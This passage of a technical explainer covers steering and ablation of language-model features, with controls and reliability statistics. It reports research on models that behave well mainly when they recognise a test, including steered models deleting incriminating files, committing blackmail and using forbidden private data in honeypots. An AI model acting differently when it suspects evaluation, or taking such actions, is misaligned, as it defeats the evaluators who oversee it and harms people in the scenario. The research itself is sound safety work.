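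Comparing a feature with a prompt can't show whether the feature caused a change. A feature may steer much less well than a prompt and still do far more than any random feature of the same size, which would be good evidence that its direction matters. Even if it steered better than the prompt, it could be working for reasons unrelated to its label.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steering can produce activations that no prompt produces. So making a model misbehave by steering doesn't show that a user could get the same result with a prompt, and failing to produce the behaviour with a prompt doesn't discredit the steering result.

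Prompting can also undermine some target behaviours. For example, telling a model that a situation is definitely not a test might make it more suspicious. Researchers who study how models act when they don't suspect a test have therefore turned to steering.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer in tests than it is. Anthropic examined this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and describes the experiments in the model's *System Card* (2025).

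The main test used 100 synthetic honeypots, invented situations that give the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in any of them. But more than 80% of the time, it also wrote that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising the tests.

Anthropic pushed the activations away from 14 directions, one at a time:

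- Four SAE features had become more active on tests of misalignment during training. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".
- Six more SAE features came from less systematic searches, for example among the features active when the model mentioned testing. Their labels included "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God".
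- Four vectors came from pairs of short prompts. One pair contrasted "The following is a fictional scenario" with "The following is a real scenario". Another contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation.

For comparison, the researchers steered the model with ten random SAE features, using vectors of the same length as those for the ten chosen features. Suppressing any of the 14 intended directions significantly reduced talk about testing. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8–9% at most, while most of the others gave rates of 1–5% or zero. The random features reduced talk about testing by less and produced no misaligned actions.

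This is fairly good evidence that the choice of feature mattered. A single random feature could have a true misalignment rate of up to about 3% and still show no misaligned actions in the test. But there were none in roughly 1,000 responses across ten random features, so it is unlikely that pushes of this size generally cause misbehaviour. The evidence is also stronger when more of the chosen features had an effect. If only one of the 20 features had raised the rate, there would be a 50% chance of it being among the chosen ten by luck. If four had, the chance that all four were among the chosen ten would be about 4%.

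The random features are a weaker comparison for the four prompt-pair vectors, because they were matched only to the SAE features. Anthropic gave all the SAE features the same length but let the lengths of the prompt-pair vectors vary. The prompt-pair vectors would need their own controls, made from pairs of prompts about something irrelevant. Anthropic also set the steering strengths by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effects that didn't badly degrade the text. It recommends more systematic methods for future work.

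The effect varied from test to test:

| Test | Talk about testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The research sabotage test had only 50 prompts, so "a few percent" means one or a few responses. In the financial crimes test, the model seldom mentioned testing and still behaved well, which is reassuring in a different way. Even with steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, whose rates were about 11% on the honeypots and over 40% on research sabotage. An earlier training snapshot was more sensitive, and suppressing some directions in it raised misbehaviour on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's rate.

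Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer simulated conversations, where another model played the other parts and looked for concerning behaviour. Several directions made such behaviour more common, and the strongest effects were well outside the range that random features produced. In one conversation, the researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature while the model was training a content filter. The unsteered model had refused to use private data marked "DO NOT USE", but the steered model used it after writing that this violated the policy.

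### Unrelated directions in GLM-5

In 2026, the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated this kind of experiment on GLM-5, a model with public weights. The test scenario gave the model an opportunity to commit blackmail. Smith describes the team's post in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. The article is AI-generated and contains no blackmail rates, so it's better treated as a description of the pattern than as a measurement.

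The team made steering vectors from pairs of sentences about testing and real use, and added them at all layers at once. They made comparison vectors the same way from sentences unrelated to testing or ethics. One pair differed only in whether a woman placed a book on the bottom or top shelf. According to Smith, this book vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to frequent remarks about being in a test and no blackmail.

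The book vector therefore passed the reversal test, since steering in opposite directions didn't cause the same kind of damage. The team also tested mathematics and the use of software tools to catch any serious loss of ability. But a book's location is not a plausible reason for GLM-5 to blackmail someone. The vector presumably overlaps with something else that affects the model's choice, or pushes along a direction that later layers happen to be sensitive to.

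The contrast with Claude Sonnet 4.5 has several possible explanations besides the difference between the models. Steering every layer is a bigger intervention than steering one, and vectors made from sentence pairs may disturb a model more than random SAE features do. The starting rate could matter as well. If a push changes the log-odds of a behaviour by $\Delta z$, its probability $p$ changes by approximately

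$$\Delta p \approx p\,(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

The same small push has about 25 times as much effect on a behaviour that happens half the time as on one that happens 1% of the time. A model about equally likely to blackmail or refuse would therefore respond to almost any intervention. A low starting rate might help explain why random features had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it can't explain why some of the chosen features had a larger effect from the same starting rate.

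Unrelated vectors seem useful as a baseline even though they aren't neutral, because they show how much steering changes the model's behaviour when the vector doesn't represent the intended concept. Smith's article advises laboratories to rely less on them for that reason, but without the book vector, the team would have had no reason to doubt the intended one. The GLM-5 results support using many unrelated vectors and checking whether the intended ones stand out as a group. By Smith's account, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detected a real effect of evaluation awareness, but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

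### Belief, talk or behaviour?

Even if a direction clearly outperforms the directions it is compared with, it may not have worked in the way its label suggests. For example, suppressing evaluation awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention testing less and misbehave more. Safety researchers are interested in the possibility that this changed the model's "belief", meaning its internal information that the situation is a test. If that explanation is right, the steered model's behaviour shows how it would act in real use.

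Steering might instead have changed only what the model wrote about testing. Remarks such as "this looks like a test" are an unreliable measure of belief, because a model can act on information that it never mentions. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no such remarks from most of the open-weight models surveyed. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found a similar split between what models say and what they do. They applied the same steering at the same strength while models filled in questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the models' self-reports and their behaviour.

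If steering had changed only the model's remarks about being tested, the misbehaviour would still need explaining. The remarks themselves may affect what follows. Once a model has written that it is probably in a test, that sentence becomes part of the text it continues from and may encourage caution. Anthropic acknowledges that its longer conversations fit this explanation as well as a change in belief. One honeypot response counts against it. The unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files without ever mentioning a test, so steering had no remark to remove, yet the steered model deleted them. Researchers could test this more widely by using only prompts where the unsteered model makes no such remark, or by starting the model's answer for it so that it has no room to make one.

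The third explanation is that steering acted on the misbehaviour directly. The direction for "this is fictional" might partly overlap with one for behaving ethically, so that steering away from the first weakens both. Steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning. Anthropic raises both possibilities, and notes that the model deleted the files without the reasoning that normally accompanies misbehaviour on such prompts. Anthropic argues against the overlap on the grounds that its prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the texts that activate its features don't seem to be about ethics.

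The GLM-5 result weakens that argument considerably, because sentences about a bookshelf don't mention good or bad conduct either. A vector's source shows which contrast the researchers intended, but the vector may contain much more.

Another experiment illustrates how hard it is to isolate one idea. In *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B with a vector made from prompts about automatic grading and prompts about human evaluation, and the model behaved worse. They interpret this as evidence that the model has a separate, less aligned persona for situations that resemble its training. A commenter suggested that the model may instead associate the word "human" with honesty and cooperation, so that steering away from "human" brings out the opposite. The result fits both interpretations because the prompts that changed the grader's identity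 also changed whether the word "human" appeared.

Activations recorded without steering provide some evidence. Anthropic collected ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots from the earlier snapshot. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the activity of four of the features predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance. This suggests that these features play a small role in normal operation, but the evidence is only correlational.

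### A model with a known answer

If steering makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GLM-5 misbehave in a test, researchers can't check whether the model would have misbehaved in real use, so they don't know whether steering produced the right result. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* by building a model that behaves differently in tests and in real use.

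The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, writing type hints in Python, which are optional notes on what kind of data each part of a program expects. They first continued the model's training on documents that described it as using type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, and on others that described a particular cue as a sure sign of a test. They then trained it further to write type hints in test settings. The finished model wrote more type hints in tests than in deployment, so a successful intervention would make it write code in a test as it does in deployment. Steering against evaluation awareness achieved this.

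The steering vector came from the model before this training, when it had not yet learned to connect tests with type hints, so the vector was unlikely to contain an instruction about type hints. More plausibly, steering weakened the model's recognition of the test, and this changed the trained behaviour. Type hints also have no obvious connection with ethics, so an accidental overlap between the vector and good conduct would not explain the change. And because type hints are part of the code, a change only in what the model wrote about testing would not count as a change in the trained behaviour.

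Type hints are optional and easy to leave out, so a general disturbance to the model could still reduce them. Researchers therefore need comparison directions just as much here, but this case has the advantage that they can check how close each direction brings the model to its known deployment behaviour.

The result shows that steering can recover deployment behaviour, at least where training has tied that behaviour to an explicit idea of being tested. It might not do so in a commercial model, where awareness of testing may be mixed up with caution, fiction and ethics in ways nobody designed. There is also no known correct answer to check a commercial model's steered behaviour against.

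Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 scores whether internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice. On 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, the score was high enough to count as a connection, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A judge model assigned the scores after reviewing each transcript and the internal evidence, so a high score records an apparent influence on a choice without testing what the model would have chosen if it had not suspected a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the assessment hardly estimates the size or direction of the resulting change in behaviour.

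## What does removing a feature show that amplifying it does not?

Ablating a feature tests whether the model relies on it for a behaviour when nobody is steering, while amplifying it tests whether it can produce that behaviour. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. For example, amplifying a feature for sadness might make any answer gloomy, even if the gloomy answers the model writes without steering come from other features. A model might also need a feature for California to name the state's capital, although amplifying that feature would only make it write about California.

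Conclusions from ablation and steering hold only for the conditions tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that "ablation suggests necessity on a distribution; steering suggests sufficiency in a context". A different feature might produce the same behaviour on other prompts, and steering may bypass the computation that would normally activate the steered feature.

Pushing the activations away from a direction is closer to steering than to ablation. Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, using vectors of a chosen length, which can change the activations even where the feature is off. The misbehaviour that followed therefore doesn't establish that the model normally behaves well because of the feature.

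### Three ways to remove a feature

The most limited method subtracts what the feature itself adds to the activations:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Removing a feature is the same as clamping it to zero, and papers usually call this zero ablation. It changes nothing at tokens where the feature is off.

Projection removes everything that lies along the feature's direction, whatever put it there:

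$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{n}_i)\,\mathbf{n}_i, \qquad \mathbf{n}_i = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert}$$

It also works for steering vectors that don't come from an SAE and so have no activation to subtract.

Mean ablation replaces the feature's activation with $\bar{f}_i$, its average over a set of texts:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(\bar{f}_i - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

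Mean ablation sets a feature to its average value, so the typical amount of the feature remains but the model loses the information about how this text differs from others. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used mean ablation on sentences built from templates, with a separate average for each position in the sentence.

A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose the activation vector has only two entries and two features are active. Feature A has direction (1, 0) and activation 2, and feature B has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5. Together they give 2(1, 0) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). If A's average activation is 0.5, the results are:

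| Method | Activations afterwards | Amount left along A's direction |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | (5, 4) | 5 |
| Subtract A's contribution | (3, 4) | 3 |
| Replace A with its average | (3.5, 4) | 3.5 |
| Project out A's direction | (0, 4) | 0 |

Subtraction leaves B's contribution of (3, 4) unchanged. But B overlaps with A, so later layers that respond to A's direction still receive 3 of the original 5. Projection removes those 3 as well, which also removes part of B's contribution. Measured along B's direction, the activation is 5 after subtraction but 3.2 after projection. Here projection has the same effect as clamping A to −3.

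If a behaviour persists after subtraction but not after projection, the model may have been relying on B. Directions in a real SAE usually overlap far less than these two, but hundreds of features can be active on one token, and their small overlaps can add up.

Projecting out several directions one after another can also leave part of them behind. In the example, removing A's direction and then B's gives (−1.92, 1.44), which again has a component along A's. Removing both completely would give (0, 0). *LangFIR* (2026) uses this one-after-another method on SAE features that are specific to a language. Little remains when the directions are nearly perpendicular. Removing a language's top two features in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B worsened the model's predictions mainly on text in that language.

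The neutral value also matters. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help four language models judge whether a statement is true. They paired each true statement with a false version and placed every ablation on one scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the value that the researcher gives the neuron, $m$ is the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the other statement minus its value on this one. When $\lambda$ is +1, the neuron keeps its own value. When $\lambda$ is 0, its value no longer distinguishes the statements, and when $\lambda$ is −1, it has the other statement's value.

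Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false version. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a $\lambda$ of −5, so an ablation meant to remove the signal for "true" produces a greatly exaggerated signal for "false". Mean ablation gives a $\lambda$ near 0 on average, but $\lambda$ can be far from 0 for pairs on which the neuron's values hardly differ. SAE features should have less of this problem, because most are off on most texts and zero is an ordinary value for them. A feature that is active on every prompt in a test could still have it.

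### Setting up the test

The prompts should elicit the behaviour and activate the feature. Otherwise there is either no behaviour to remove or no feature activation to ablate.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, were strict about the first condition. They wanted to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models, and started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Gemma 2B answered 44% correctly, but some of those answers were probably guesses because each question had only four options. So they kept only the 172 questions that the model got right in all 24 possible orders of the options.

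When a model's behaviour is random, testing ablation only on prompts that produced the behaviour once can make the ablation look more effective than it is. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 prompts half the time. A researcher who keeps the about 50 prompts that it refused and generates new answers will find that about 25 of the refusals disappear without any ablation. The right comparison for the ablated answers is therefore a new set of unablated answers to the same selected prompts.

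An ablation succeeds on a prompt only if the behaviour is gone and the answer is still coherent, because a model that produces gibberish doesn't refuse requests either. If ablating a feature ends 80 of 100 refusals but 50 of those 80 new answers are incoherent, the success rate is 30%.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports removing a direction associated with answers that "derail". The direction was projected out of all 80 layers of the model, because later layers could otherwise write it back in. This reduced derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another, while removing a random direction left 19 and 23. The model apparently relied on the direction for much of the behaviour, though not all of it. However, random directions are a weaker comparison for ablation than for steering.

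But a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 contains very little to remove. If the activations have $D$ entries, its average share of their squared length is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u})^2\right]}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2} = \frac{1}{D}$$

and $D$ is usually in the thousands. A direction taken from real activations tends to contain much more, so removing it is a bigger change whatever it means. It is fairer to compare it with other features that are about as active.

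In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared removing selected SAE features from Gemma 2 2B with removing other, similar features. In one of their tasks, the prompt assigned labels to sets of trigger words, and the model had to spot a set among unrelated words and give its label. They chose nine features that were active on nearly all of these prompts and subtracted them together at the last token. On prompts that the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead removed nine randomly drawn features of similar frequency and strength, accuracy averaged 93.6% over 20 draws.

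That is strong evidence that the model relied on the nine features as a group. As Hoang and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the model needed every one of them.

### Features as intermediate steps

Ablation can also identify features that a model uses to reach an answer, even if the concepts they represent never appear in the text. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To continue correctly with "Sacramento", the model would have to connect the player to California, then California to its capital.

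Templeton and colleagues clamped each active feature to zero, one token at a time. They measured how much this lowered the logit of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the most likely wrong capital. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

Several of these features would have been hard to find by looking for strong activations. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was 97th. Of the ten most active features, three were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect. Strong activations often reflect punctuation or particular words, which may have little to do with the answer.

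Ablating every feature separately is slow, because each ablation needs its own run of the model. Templeton and colleagues therefore also computed an estimate called attribution:

$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}$ measures how sensitive the difference between the two logits is to each entry of the activations. Attribution would match the ablation effect exactly if the later layers responded in proportion to every change. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also in the top ten by ablation, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.8. Attribution is therefore much better than activation strength for choosing which features to ablate.

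A related sentence about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the answer is Boston, supports this account of the intermediate steps. The Bryant and Lakers features again mattered most, but removing the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. If those features helped with any sentence about Bryant, removing them should have mattered here too.

Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they used other choices in place of "Albany", the method sometimes found general features for trivia questions or geography. They also measured a difference between logits, and a feature can change that difference a lot without changing the model's answer.

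### When removing a feature changes nothing

A model can rely on a feature even when ablating it has no effect, because other parts of the model may make up for the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers can partly compensate for an ablated layer in a model with 7 billion parameters. They studied attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score (logit) of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the score lost to the ablation.

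Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models also compensate for the removal of a single attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer. The compensation was partial and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the loss so that the ablated model predicted the next token better than before. Perhaps 30% of it came from the model's final normalisation. Removing part of the activation vector usually shortens it, and the normalisation then amplifies the rest. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cites models' resilience to swapping whole layers as further evidence of self-repair.

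Ahmad and colleagues argue that this compensation isn't a reaction to the ablation at all. They measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the true-or-false verdict as they varied $\lambda$ for the neurons that mainly carry it. Between −1 and +1, the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on those neurons. The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 units, and negative for 52 of them. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights because they push against the signal in the ordinary model and push less when the signal weakens.

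Suppose a feature adds 1 to a token's logit and another component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the feature also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3. The ablation correctly measures the feature's net effect, but that is much smaller than the feature's own contribution of 1.

Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at a single token and chose units whose output was related to words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, which suggests the mechanism varies. All of these experiments concern layers, heads or neurons, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show the same effect, but it would be rash to assume they don't.

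A concept may also be spread over several features. Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE had one San Francisco feature, which split into eleven more specific ones in their largest. Removing one of the eleven might change little. If either of two features is enough to produce a behaviour, removing just one has no effect, and only removing both shows that the model relies on them. This is a good reason to ablate features in groups, although the result doesn't show which features in the group matter.

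The SAE may also have missed part of the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whatever an SAE misses stays in the reconstruction error, which zero ablation preserves by design.

The choice of SAE can therefore determine the result. Hoang and colleagues tested a model's ability to copy from earlier in the prompt, removing five features from each of two types of SAE trained on the same layer. Accuracy fell to 65.1% with a TopK SAE, but only to 95.7% with a ReLU SAE, for which removing random features gave 98.3%. A researcher who had only the ReLU SAE might have concluded that the model hardly relied on any such features.

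Averages over prompts can also hide an effect. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features in many contexts and found that few changed the logits in a consistent direction. A feature that helps with copying, for example, may support whichever word the prompt requires. If removing it lowers a token's logit on some prompts and raises it on others, the average change could be close to zero.

### Clamping below zero

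If zero ablation has no effect, a researcher may try setting the feature to a negative value. Farrell and colleagues did this with a feature in Gemma 2B that was active on text about evolution and natural selection, using a test question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature at zero, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%, and a value of −5 made little difference. Between −18 and −20, the model became more than 99% confident in a wrong answer.

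The result at zero gives no sign that the model needed the feature for this question, though any of the explanations above could account for that. The result at −20 shows that pushing along this direction can make the model answer wrongly. But a strongly negative clamp is a form of steering, so this result doesn't show that the correct answer depended on the feature.

Whether the model relies on a feature matters less to someone who only wants to block the knowledge. Accuracy on unrelated exam questions didn't fall until the clamp went beyond −30, and the model got the bat question wrong in 19 of the 24 orders. Blocking more topics required more features and did more damage. On Gemma 2 2B, clamping at least ten features could lower the biology score about as far as an existing fine-tuning method did, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell further. The intervention didn't change the weights,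 so the knowledge remained in them.

Farrell and colleagues then checked whether the features' directions mattered. They still used the SAE to detect biology, but whenever one of the chosen features became active, they pushed along the direction of a random feature instead. This blocked much less knowledge on Gemma 2 2B, but worked just as well as the original intervention on Gemma 2B, where the original may simply have disrupted the computation whenever a biology question came up.

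*AbsTopK* (2025) describes a later version of this test that limits the damage in advance by considering only settings that keep accuracy above 0.99 on MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions. The reported result is the best unlearning achieved among those settings.

### When the behaviour disappears for another reason

An intervention can improve a score without suppressing the behaviour it was aimed at. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, compares steering against social stereotypes in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and fine-tuned models, which have had further training. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended in the pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, a difference that was not visible in the overall scores.

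Suppose 50% of a model's answers are stereotyped, 20% are irrelevant and 30% are good. The share of good answers rises to 45% if stereotyped answers fall to 35% or if irrelevant ones fall to 5%. A researcher who reports only the share of good answers can't tell whether the model has become less biased. Counting each kind of answer separately would show whether it has.

The workshop paper used steering, but ablation scores can mislead in the same way. The paper hypothesises that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours become entangled. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) also attributes spillover between categories of behaviour to shared directions. In the worked example, projecting out A damaged B for the same reason.

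Even when a model relies on a feature, the feature may not represent the behaviour. Removing the Kobe Bryant feature makes "Sacramento" less likely, but that doesn't make it a feature for state capitals. We can identify the feature's role only by testing prompts that share some of the steps but not others, such as the question about the team's rival.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues ran an ablation experiment that measured both what they wanted to remove and what they wanted to keep. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia 70M, a very small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then tested it on biographies of male and female professors and nurses in equal numbers.

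Marks and colleagues found 67 SAE features that influenced the classifier. For each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it and the tokens its removal affected. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession and set those to zero. The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched each person's profession and gender, and the accuracy on profession for the worst of the four groups.

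| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Ablating these features reduced the match with gender almost to chance but raised accuracy on profession by 26.6 points, from 61.9% to 88.5%. General damage would probably have pushed both figures towards 50%, the score for guessing. The classifier had therefore been relying on these features for gender, and it could still recognise professions without them. The ablation achieved (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 86%, of the improvement achieved by training the classifier on balanced data. *AbsTopK* describes a benchmark score of this form.

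Marks and colleagues retrained the classifier on the same biased data, in which gender predicts profession perfectly, as a further test of how much gender information remained. If the remaining features had still revealed gender clearly, the classifier would probably have learned to use it again, but the match between its predictions and gender fell slightly further.

The neurons did worse even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose them, an advantage the people judging the features didn't have. When they used the balanced data to choose 55 features, accuracy on profession was again 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%. In this case, human judgement about which features to remove was at least as good as using the correct labels to choose them.

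*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the experiment on three language models, using a sparse linear classifier to find the candidate features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) instead uses an SAE specialised for rare concepts. It reports a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy over a general SAE, and predictions that matched gender less often. The specialised SAE's extra features accounted for some of the general SAE's reconstruction error, which ablating the general SAE's features could not have removed.

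## Does the effect hold on other prompts and tasks?

An overall score can hide very poor results for one group, as it did with Marks and colleagues' original classifier. Similarly, a steering intervention that works on average may do nothing on some prompts and have the opposite of the intended effect on others. It may also work on every prompt in one test but fail on other kinds of prompts.

### What an average can hide

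Suppose a researcher steers a model towards corrigibility and tests it on ten multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measure how much steering raises the logit of the corrigible answer relative to the other answer. One steering vector raises it by 1 on all ten questions. Another has the same average effect, but raises it by 3 on five questions and lowers it by 1 on the other five.

If the probability of the corrigible answer started at 50% on every question, the first vector would raise it to 73% on all of them. The second would raise it to 95% on half of the questions and lower it to 27% on the rest.

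### Prompts that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this variation prompt by prompt. They steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 multiple-choice datasets covering subjects such as corrigibility, political views and personality. For each dataset, they built a steering vector from 40% of the questions by subtracting average activations, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). They used another 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and tested on the remaining half.

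They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded $m(\alpha)$, the logit of the intended answer minus the logit of the other one. They defined steerability as the slope of the straight line that best fits these seven values. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope simplifies to

$$s = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, m(\alpha_k)}{\sum_k \alpha_k^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_k \alpha_k\, m(\alpha_k)$$

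On several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on them. Computing logits involves no random sampling, so random variation between runs doesn't explain these reversals. Some may be too small to change the model's answer, though.

The letter of the intended answer explained part of the variation. Although Tan and colleagues had put that answer under A and B equally often when they built the vectors, many vectors worked much better when it had one particular letter, and the better letter differed between datasets. This could easily produce the second vector in the example above. If a vector adds 1 to the intended answer and 2 to whichever answer is B, the net effect is 3 when the intended answer is B and −1 when it is A. Swapping the options cancels the letter's influence on the average, but not on individual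 answers. On other datasets, neither the letter nor the wording of the options explained most of the variation.

Increasing the steering strength is a poor fix for prompts that don't respond. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts didn't respond to steering at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logits, but it often made the text incoherent or off topic.

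Results vary similarly for free-text answers. The 1.4 million steered answers in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* cover 150 concepts, with the same 50 prompts for each. Excluding cases where the unsteered answer already expressed the concept, steering succeeded in 11% to 23% of cases overall, depending on the model and method. These rates include strengths that were too weak or too strong, so they understate what a well-chosen strength could achieve. The useful range of strengths varied a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

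### Why some steering vectors are unreliable

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the training examples that predict these reversals. They built CAA vectors for Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of the same kind, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

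A CAA vector is an average of differences. For training question $i$, let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ be the activations with the intended answer minus those with the other answer. The vector and the agreement among its training examples are then

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\boldsymbol{\delta}_i, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\boldsymbol{\delta}_i, \mathbf{v})$$

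An agreement near 1 means the examples all point in nearly the same direction. If their directions vary widely, the average may not be close to any of them. For example, the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each.

Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate groups along $\mathbf{v}$. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model has no single coherent direction for the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a thesis on the same question, adds that one fixed vector is too simple to approximate many behaviours, because the model may not represent them along a straight line.

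This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation between datasets on one model. An analysis of individual failures in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) fits it fairly well. In the most common type of failure, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the family of concepts, the prompt's activations already pointed away from the steering direction.

Changing the format of the training prompts didn't help much. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and an answer already filled in. No format clearly did better than the others, although different formats sometimes produced vectors for the same behaviour that pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

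A researcher can compute the agreement before steering anything, so it is an easily obtained warning sign for CAA vectors. SAE features don't come from pairs of examples, so they have no such differences to compare. None of these studies steered with SAE features, but Shafran and Geva's finding that the best direction for a concept changes considerably from prompt to prompt gives reason to expect similar variation in their effects.

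### New questions, new subjects and new instructions

An effect that carries over to new questions of the same kind can still weaken on a new subject. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested CAA vectors for seven behaviours on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj fixed the layer and strength for each vector before testing it on new questions. Across 109 interventions, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the questions used to choose these settings and 0.124 on the new ones, so the choice of settings had hardly inflated the results.

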